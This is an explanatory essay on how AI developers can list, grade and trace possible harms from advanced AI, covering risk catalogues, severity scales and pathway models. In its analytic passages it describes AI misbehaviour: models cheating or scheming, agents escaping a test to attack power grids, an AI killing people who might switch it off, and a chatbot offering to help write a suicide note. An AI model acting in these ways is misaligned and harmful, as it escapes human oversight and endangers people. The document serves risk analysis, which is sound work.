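# Analysing the Possible Harms of Advanced AI While Developing It

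## The question and the background it needs

People who develop advanced AI systems also have to judge what harm those systems could do. Some harm is already happening, such as criminals using AI models in cyberattacks and chatbots giving misleading advice. Other harms have not happened yet, and the worst of these would be disasters that kill millions of people or end human control over the future. Developers' decisions about what to train, what to test before release, when to slow down and whether to keep building at all depend on how they judge these harms.

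The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the knowledge needed to analyse its possible harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers know which data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, partly to protect trade secrets. The leading companies also run internal models that are more capable than any the public can use. A university can hardly build its own copy to check, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So the people who know most about a model's dangers are often the people making it stronger, and they work for firms that may lose ground to competitors if the analysis favours waiting.

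Outside reviewers depend on the same firms. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers.

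However, developers do not know about every harm, because some appear only once ordinary people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

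### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In *pretraining*, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. For text, the network usually predicts the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

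Developers then refine it, largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards the outputs that developers want and penalises the others. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Neither kind of reward captures everything the developers intend, which leaves room for *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

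After that, the developer deploys the model, often inside the company first. Staff connect it to tools and let it act as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The developer may later release the model to the public, either by giving customers access through a website or programming interface or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

A developer can still change course at each of these stages, though some options are better than others. Before pretraining, it can decide not to spend the money, or it can remove dangerous material from the data. According to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filtering can keep a model from learning about biological threats. During reinforcement learning, the developer can change what earns a reward, or discard the result and start again from the base model. It can also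 change course before wide internal use. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a mandatory alignment test for its Astra model before broader use within the company. Testing this early makes sense because a model with access to a company's computers could do damage before any customer has seen it.

After release, a developer that runs the model on its own machines can watch how people use it, close accounts, update the model or withdraw it. Publishing the weights is the only step in the sequence that cannot be undone, because nobody can recall copies that are already on other people's computers.

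### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. Finding a cheaper way to train a model is clearly capability research, and developing a test that catches a model deceiving its users is clearly safety research. A lot of work is both. For example, training a model on human preferences makes it less likely to produce abusive text and also makes it a product that people will pay for.

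An experiment from April 2026, which Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, shows how closely the two can sit together. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more able than they are. The scoring had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

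$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours by proposing hypotheses, running tests and sharing findings with one another. The computing cost about $18,000. The humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

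The purpose here was safety, but a method that gets good work out of a strong model without a supply of correct answers would also make that model more useful, and agents that can run a safety project can probably run a capability project. OpenAI openly aims for this overlap. Lehane describes a plan for automated researchers, under human supervision, that would advance both deep learning (the technique behind current models) and alignment. Calling a project safety research therefore describes its aim, and its effects on capability and safety need to be assessed separately from that aim.

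### Harm, hazard and risk

In everyday speech, people use the following terms loosely, which causes trouble later. *Harm* is damage to people or to things they value. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm. A model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus is a hazard even if nobody ever asks for it. *Probability* is how likely a given harm is over a stated period, and the same figure means something very different per year than per century. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. *Risk* combines probability and severity.

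The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each outcome, $p_i$, by its severity, $s_i$, and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Two hypothetical systems each cause an expected ten deaths a year. The first has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of one that kills a million. The first will probably have its accident within a decade or so, and engineers can learn from it. The second will almost certainly have a clean record until the disaster, and if the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the risk is ten times what everyone thought. The expected number of deaths also doesn't show whether a society could recover. For reasons like these, some AI developers use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

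Tests of AI models mostly identify hazards, such as a model's ability to give expert-level laboratory instructions. The resulting risk depends on who would use the instructions and what would stand in their way, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found those barriers hard to assess.

### Soon or late, small or large

A harm from AI can be small or huge, whether it arrives soon or much later. People often contrast "near-term harms" with "long-term risks" as if the nearer ones were always small and the distant ones always huge.

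A harm can come soon and be small, as when a model writes flawed code that takes a shop's website down for an afternoon. It can also come soon and be large. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If the models could give that help, an attack would not require a better model. A late, small harm could occur in writing, one of the occupations where there are signs of falling demand for beginners. If a publishing house stops hiring them, it may have no experienced editors in ten years. The standard example of a late, large harm is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the systems of that time as not yet capable enough for this to happen,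 but improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

Mixing up the two distinctions can lead people to assume that there is plenty of time to deal with "long-term" harms, or that little is at stake in "near-term" ones. The size of a harm also depends on whether one counts a single case or the total. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. There is no clear evidence that chatbots cause such conditions, but even a slight worsening across that many people would add up to a lot of harm.

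The quality of the evidence also varies. Researchers can count harms that are already occurring, but for many of the large harms they have to rely on laboratory studies, theory and models of what might happen.

### AI in late 2026

AI agents can now finish many technical tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year if the pace held. AI also does a growing part of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the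 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. These trends make the question of harm pressing because people have less time to study one model before the next arrives, and because AI systems now help to shape their successors, so a flaw in one could pass to another.

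These numbers are good evidence that progress is fast, but weaker evidence of how fast. Lorica notes that METR's factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The 26% is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple need not be equally difficult each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

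Which tasks the tests contain also matters. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Models lag behind on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's data suggest the same. The company asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off on a detour, and its best model in April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

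People disagree about what this means for the next year or two. Lehane writes that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors without people, "is not happening today". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) do not say that it is, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By then, roughly, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching this point before 2029. If the new forecast is right, some dangers that people had expected late are likely to come soon, and they will be no smaller.

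Even people with unusual access can read the same evidence differently. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evidence takes time to gather, and acting without it can also do harm, through a needless delay or a badly chosen rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, and a researcher deciding whether to start the next training run is in much the same position.

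### The tasks of a careful researcher

Such a researcher has to begin by listing the bad outcomes and grading their severity, which is difficult because sources set different thresholds for a catastrophe. The next step is to trace how a failure in a model could grow into a disaster. This shows where someone could intervene, and it makes the outcome definite enough to assign a probability. With rough estimates of severity and likelihood, the researcher can divide effort between present harms and possible catastrophes, and can choose and publish work that lowers risk more than it adds capability. The researcher also needs to set conditions in advance for slowing down or stopping, because some decisions are better made before there is pressure to continue. A more basic question is whether to build such systems at all, followed by the personal question of whether to stay at a laboratory, change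 one's work there, or leave, as some researchers did in 2026.

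## Listing the bad outcomes and grading their severity

Many people have already listed the bad outcomes that advanced AI could cause, so a new analysis can build on their lists. These differ greatly in what they contain and how they group it. Some sort outcomes by cause, and others by the course of events that leads to disaster. Using one list of each kind is worthwhile because the two kinds have different gaps.

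### Sorting by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories of risk. *Misuse* is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, through manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal content such as deepfakes. *Malfunctions* are failures of the systems themselves, from unreliable answers to loss of control. *Systemic risks* come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

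*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses nearly the same division to show where someone could intervene. If the problem is a criminal using the model, a developer can restrict access or watch for suspicious use. If the problem is the model's own behaviour, the developer has to change the training. Neither response would do much about mass unemployment, which is a matter for governments.

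The drawback is that this groups very different outcomes together. The malfunctions category, for example, includes both an invented legal citation and the possible end of human control. Readers can also easily mistake such a list for a complete one. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It states that its categories are not exhaustive, but someone who copied only the table of contents would have a list of eight risks that doesn't mention privacy.

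*The AI risk repository* (2024) is a better starting point for a broad list of risks. Slattery and colleagues built this database from 74 earlier classifications and sorted its 1,725 risks into 24 types in seven domains.

| Domain | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
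| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralisation of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
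| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from many interacting AI systems |

The table is useful for checking that nothing obvious is missing. It includes an entry for the welfare of AI systems, in case some turn out to be able to suffer. But it is not complete, since Slattery and colleagues coded only 1,506 of their 1,725 risks (87%) under these types. Its 24 entries also don't show how a disaster would come about, or which of the harms would occur together.

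### Sorting by story

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, works backwards. In an essay of July 2026 on the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly and asks what could have led to that. He comes up with five families of scenarios, which can overlap:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
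- AI systems escape human control and disempower people or harm them on a huge scale.
- A few people take control of a democratic country, through extreme wealth or by turning it into an authoritarian state.
- The balance of power between countries shifts, and authoritarian states come to dominate the democracies.
- Many things go wrong at once and no single cause stands out. Barak calls this the "hot mess" and thinks it the likeliest of the five if things do end badly.

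A remedy for one bad outcome can make another worse, which stories show and categories tend to hide. Restricting the best models to a few trusted parties makes it harder for a terrorist to use them, but it also gives a few people control of those models, which is how some of the power-seizure stories begin. A list sorted by cause puts these two risks in different places, so readers can miss the conflict.

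The five families, however, leave out small harms. None of them covers a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster, unless there are enough such cases to destabilise a country. The choice of stories also depends on the author. Barak writes as an American about outcomes that are bad for the United States or for humanity. He argues that a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free, but an author elsewhere might well have picked a different fourth family.

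Analysts can combine the two methods by writing down at least one concrete event for each of the 24 types. For "disinformation", the event could be that a faked recording changes the result of an election. The stories then help analysts find events that would make each other worse and remedies that would conflict.

Another way to check the list is to consider who or what would be harmed. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished ten areas of harm when they asked 272 experts to rate the 24 types: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. If one of these areas is not affected by any event on the list, something is probably missing.

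### From one death to extinction

The events on a good list range from the death of one person to the death of everyone. A suicide to which a chatbot may have contributed belongs at the small end. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The chatbot's role in causing his death is still unproven. According to the lawsuit, quoted in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), the boy wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him. The chatbot advised him against it and later offered to help him write a note. Carlini tells his readers that he works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that such failures can happen, but pointed out that the model responds safely in almost all conversations. Seven more lawsuits with similar allegations followed in November 2025.

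Criminals have committed fraud by using AI to clone the voice of an executive or a relative and ask for money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some executives have transferred millions to such callers, and in one study listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody knows how common these frauds are, partly because victims are embarrassed to report them.

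Some beginners have probably lost job openings to AI already, since demand for them seems to be falling in fields such as writing. Mass unemployment is still a prediction. Studies up to December 2025 found no effect on total employment, and economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that AI takes over. Carlini suspects that when AI can do 90% of the work in a profession, many companies will dismiss 90% of the staff instead of making a much better product.

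Criminals and state-linked groups are also already using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same skill helps people repair software, and Barak expects defenders to gain more from AI in the end, though he allows that attackers may adopt it faster. A hospital or city hall cannot afford staff to install every update and watch the network all night, but it may be able to afford AI agents that do. So far, no AI-assisted attack has crippled a whole country.

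The remaining outcomes have not happened, so the case for each rests on argument. An *engineered pandemic* is a worry because knowledge may be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Barak thinks that many people could obtain the materials and equipment, whereas few could obtain those for a nuclear weapon. Controlled studies suggest that AI can help people develop weapons considerably more than the internet alone can, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for larger studies to confirm this. An attacker would still have to produce and spread a pathogen without anyone noticing.

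A *seizure of power by a few people* has always required many others to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Barak worries that a government could give this work to AI systems that would not leak, resign or blow the whistle when it targeted its opponents. Parliaments and courts have also been slower than governments to adopt AI, so they might be too slow to stop such a government. A very mild early example comes from the private sector. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, looked up Musk's opinion when users asked about Israel and Palestine, and repeated it to them. The company said this was unintended and that it had fixed the problem.

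*Loss of control* would require AI systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Barak thinks current models mostly lack the tendency. In his view, they may cheat, for instance by following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose, but they are still working on the task rather than secretly pursuing their own plan, which he calls "bounded misalignment". This is more an impression than a result, since he offers no precise definition and accepts that scheming could appear in more capable models. Some people also object that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice.

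The last outcome is *extinction*. Barak retells a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI escapes, releases a virus, obtains computing power from people desperate for a cure, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable. He finds this less realistic than a gradual version in which each AI system helps to build a less trustworthy successor. Some experts consider extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it would step in before it was too late. Researchers cannot settle this disagreement by waiting to see what happens, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

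### AI that fails and AI that works

Carlini describes a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It classifies AI by whether it works and whether it is harmful. Autocomplete works and is harmless. A chatbot that knows only about five jokes doesn't work well as a comedian, but is also harmless. Software that is supposed to recognise criminals by their faces is harmful because it doesn't work. Voice cloning works, and is harmful because the copies are convincing.

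Many present harms come from AI failures. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Lawyers have submitted briefs citing precedents that do not exist. Carlini mentions programmers who connect a model to their company's live database and don't check its work, and the model then deletes the database.

The distinction matters to a developer because progress affects the two kinds of harm differently. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at fraud. Carlini gives the example of electricity, for which data centres can already outbid households. If models become more useful, the data centres' owners will be willing to pay even more.

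Even the harm from failures may not shrink as a system becomes more reliable, because people then use it more often and for more important things. If a new model makes half as many errors per task but people give it three times as many tasks, the total number of errors goes up by half.

Some cases belong on both sides of the grid. A chatbot that goes along with a suicidal teenager is failing badly, but the same agreeableness helps make chatbots pleasant to talk to. Loss of control would require a system that is extremely good at reaching its goals but has the wrong ones. When a case is hard to place, it helps to ask who the AI is working for.

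### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

Comparing the events on a list requires a scale of severity. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a five-level scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. The following table shows three of the ten areas of harm. The last column, which is not part of the original scale, shows the amount of money divided by the number of deaths at the limits of each level.

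| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (dollars) | Democratic norms | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under 10,000 | None to minor violations | no deaths |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | Election interference | no deaths |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million | Systematic voter suppression | about 1 million |
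| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | 10,000 at the upper limit |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | 100 billion to over 10 trillion | Global democratic collapse | 100,000 at the lower limit |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a much lower threshold. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. On the Delphi scale, 51 deaths would be only "substantial", while a loss of $1 billion would be "severe".

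Grey and Segerie set a much higher threshold. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population over a wide area and humanity could still recover, and existential if recovery is impossible. Ten percent is now more than 800 million people, but mass unemployment could affect that many without killing anyone. In a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues mention, a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths.

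A pandemic that killed 2 million people would exceed OpenAI's threshold by a factor of 40,000 and reach the top level of the Delphi scale, yet it might not be a catastrophe for Grey and Segerie, depending on how they counted the people affected. The thresholds differ partly because they have different purposes. A company needs a threshold low enough that it acts before many people die, whereas Grey and Segerie are mainly interested in whether humanity could recover. Comparing two statements about "catastrophic risk" makes little sense without first checking how each author defines the term.

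### What a death is worth on the Delphi scale

The top level of the Delphi scale begins at 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars. If both are equally bad, then

$$\frac{100\ \text{billion dollars}}{1\ \text{million deaths}} = 100{,}000\ \text{dollars per death}$$

This is very little. The same calculation for OpenAI's threshold gives $20 million per death, 200 times as much. At that rate, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $20 trillion.

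The Delphi scale is also internally inconsistent. A death corresponds to about $1 million at level 3, but to only $10,000 at the top of level 4. One reason is that level 4 spans a factor of 10,000 in deaths, from about a hundred to a million, but a factor of only 100 in financial losses. Another is that Saeri and colleagues made a late change, raising the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after finding in a pilot test that some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

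Saeri and colleagues never claim that a death is worth 100,000 dollars, and they warn that the thresholds in different areas may not be equivalent. Still, when the experts gave the probability of a catastrophic outcome, they may have been thinking of an economic loss, so their figure should not be read as the probability that a million people will die. An economic loss is much easier to imagine for a risk like unemployment or false information. A casual reader can easily miss this, because the first takeaway on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "catastrophic outcomes" and the definition comes only further down.

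Calculating with the levels as if they were quantities would also be a mistake. Level 4 is not twice as bad as level 2, and an average of 3.5 cannot be converted into a number of deaths. Anyone making their own list would be safer keeping separate columns for deaths, financial losses and other harms. If someone later needs a single number, they can choose how to convert the harms to a common unit and justify that choice.

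### Decisive and accumulative risk

All these scales grade one outcome at a time, which works well only if the outcomes stay separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that they may not. It distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

*Decisive* risk is the more familiar kind, in which a sudden, enormous event destroys humanity or its prospects. In the standard illustration, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material, though it bears them no ill will. The AI is the only cause of the catastrophe, and nothing else in the world is strong enough to stop it.

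*Accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system could have ended civilisation. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer believe what their governments tell them, so attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

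One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But this mainly shows that a collapse could spread. An existential collapse would also have to be permanent, and the world recovered from the worst disruptions of COVID-19. The argument is more convincing for catastrophes from which humanity could recover, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

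A different objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that admitting the complexity is an advantage, because it gives us reason to monitor many sectors for early signs of instability, much as financial regulators do. This is a reasonable research programme, but nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question for other work. Until someone finds them, it will be hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

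Accumulative risk means that a harm can matter more than its own grade suggests, although, as Kasirzadeh says, it does not make every present harm existential. A wave of voice-cloning frauds might be graded "substantial" for the money lost, and also lead millions of people to distrust a phone call from their bank or their government in an emergency. A list should therefore record what each harm weakens, as well as how much damage it does directly.

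### Where lists and scales go wrong

The 24 types overlap, which makes double counting easy. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the attack belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues point out. Adding up the estimated deaths from each type would count the same victims twice. Counting each event once, with as many labels as it needs, avoids this.

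Many lists also mix causes with effects. One table includes both "loss of privacy", which is something that happens to a person, and "competitive dynamics", which means that companies or states race one another and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts in the Delphi study put competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. They may be right about its importance, but the harm they had in mind must come from the unsafe systems rather than the race itself, and much of it will appear again under other headings.

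The word "risk" is part of the trouble. Besides the combination of probability and severity, Kasirzadeh finds three other meanings in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, and its probability alone. Grey and Segerie avoid some of the confusion by treating races between developers, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make other risks more likely or more severe. A spreadsheet of risks could list the amplifiers in a separate column.

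Crude severity scales work worst for harms that are slow or hard to measure. Suppose fraudsters use cloned voices to take $2,000 from each of a million people. The total is $2 billion, twice OpenAI's threshold, but the fraud would probably not count as a single incident. OpenAI's definition is open-ended enough to include other severe harms, and its framework covers harmful manipulation, though the company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

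In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said that someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. A scale that counts only deaths and dollars would barely register this harm. The Delphi scale also covers malicious content, rights and privacy, but it has no area for harm to animals or AI systems, and the experts struggled to rate AI welfare on it. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that AI welfare is unimportant. When a harm does not fit the scale, it is better to describe it in words and leave the grade blank, because later readers will assume that a score of 1 was measured.

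## Tracing the steps from a failure to a catastrophe

An entry on a list of possible harms, such as "loss of control" or "cyberattack", gives an outcome but not the steps that would lead to it. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about those steps. People who doubt that AI could kill millions often think a particular step would fail, and people who want to prevent a catastrophe have to decide which step to block.

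*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In a biological attack, the hazard is a model with advanced knowledge of biology, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass illness and death. People can intervene early in this chain, by limiting what the model can do, or later, by preparing to contain an outbreak.

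*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the later stages in more detail. To become a catastrophe, a dangerous process usually has to affect the real world, spread widely and outlast people's attempts to stop it. For the catastrophe to be existential, people must also fail to preserve or rebuild what matters. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### Working backwards from the end state

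The analyst starts by describing an end state precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. They then ask what must be true just before it, and repeat the question until the answer is something that exists today or soon could. For each step, they note what would stop it and what early signs people might notice.

Suppose more than a million people die because several countries lose power for weeks. For that many people to die, crews would have to be unable to restore the power, and food, water and medical care would have to run out. That would require an attack on many power companies at once, since neighbours can usually help when one grid fails. Nobody can have stopped the attack before then, and somebody or something must first have broken in. In this version, the intruders are a group of AI agents that have escaped from a developer's test.

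| Step | What could stop it | What people might notice early | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI agents leave a test and break into outside systems | Isolation, monitoring, better training | Agents reach the internet in tests that should not allow it | 0.5 |
| 2. Nobody stops them before they reach a power company | Security teams at the developer and elsewhere | Break-ins that go unnoticed for days | 0.4 |
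| 3. The attack spreads to grids in several countries | Separate networks, different software | Many power companies depend on one supplier | 0.3 |
| 4. The power stays off for weeks and relief fails | Manual operation, spare parts, emergency supplies | Crews fail to restart equipment by hand in exercises | 0.2 |

Half of the barriers in this table have little to do with AI. Separate networks and spare parts would help just as much if a terrorist, rather than the agents, carried out the first step. An analyst who works forwards from a misbehaving model can easily miss this because they are focused on the model.

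The most obvious barrier is switching the AI off, and often that would work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it requires somebody to notice the danger in time, find every running part of the process, and be able to manage without the system. A bank that has handed its payments to AI agents might be entitled to shut them down but have no other way to make the next day's payments. Shutting them down would also not undo effects that had already spread.

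Where to put the barriers also depends on whether people want the hazard. Apart from some medical researchers, hardly anyone needs a model that can help design a pathogen, so blocking that ability upstream sacrifices little. The hazard in a gradual loss of control is an AI that is good at many jobs, which is what customers pay for. Chin therefore expects most of the work on that risk to happen downstream, in how society uses such systems and supports the people they displace.

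### Multiplying the steps

Each figure in the table is the probability that a step happens if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole route:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.012$$

With these invented numbers, the chance of the catastrophe is 1.2% over whatever period the analyst has chosen. Most people would survive it, so a further calculation is necessary for existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as

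$$p_{\text{existential, through a catastrophe}} = p_{\text{cat}} \times (1 - Q)$$

Here $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of the catastrophe. $Q$ is the probability that, if the catastrophe happens, humanity avoids all three existential endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If $Q$ were 0.95, also an invented figure, the existential risk from this route would be 1.2% × 0.05, or 0.06%.

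The formula only organises the factors, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no numbers for them. It also covers only existential outcomes that involve the catastrophe. People could lose their influence gradually without any disaster, so the total needs a second term for that possibility.

Tracking $Q$ alone can be misleading, because $Q$ can fall even when existential risk falls too. Suppose mild catastrophes have a probability of 8% and a $Q$ of 0.99, while severe ones have a probability of 2% and a $Q$ of 0.5. Existential risk is then 1.08% and the overall $Q$ is about 0.89. If better security prevents three quarters of the mild catastrophes, the risk falls slightly to 1.02%, but $Q$ drops to about 0.75 because half of the remaining catastrophes are severe.

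There is usually more than one route to a given end state. If three independent routes each have a probability of 1.2%, the chance that at least one of them happens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^3 \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6%. This is why refuting one story about an AI catastrophe doesn't get rid of the risk. On the other hand, the method is easy to abuse. A sceptic can make any route look negligible by splitting it into twenty steps and giving each one a 70% chance, and a pessimist can make the total as large as they like by inventing more routes. It helps to use few steps, and to check that the routes really are different.

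### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. In practice, people often estimate each step by itself, which gives the wrong result when the same thing makes several steps more likely.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers and power companies are in such a hurry to adopt AI that they all cut back on testing, monitoring and trained staff. In that case the four steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Otherwise they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so someone who looked at one step at a time would notice nothing unusual. But the probability of the whole route is now

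$$0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6) + 0.8 \times (0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1) \approx 0.062$$

or 6.2%, about five times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which everyone is in a hurry.

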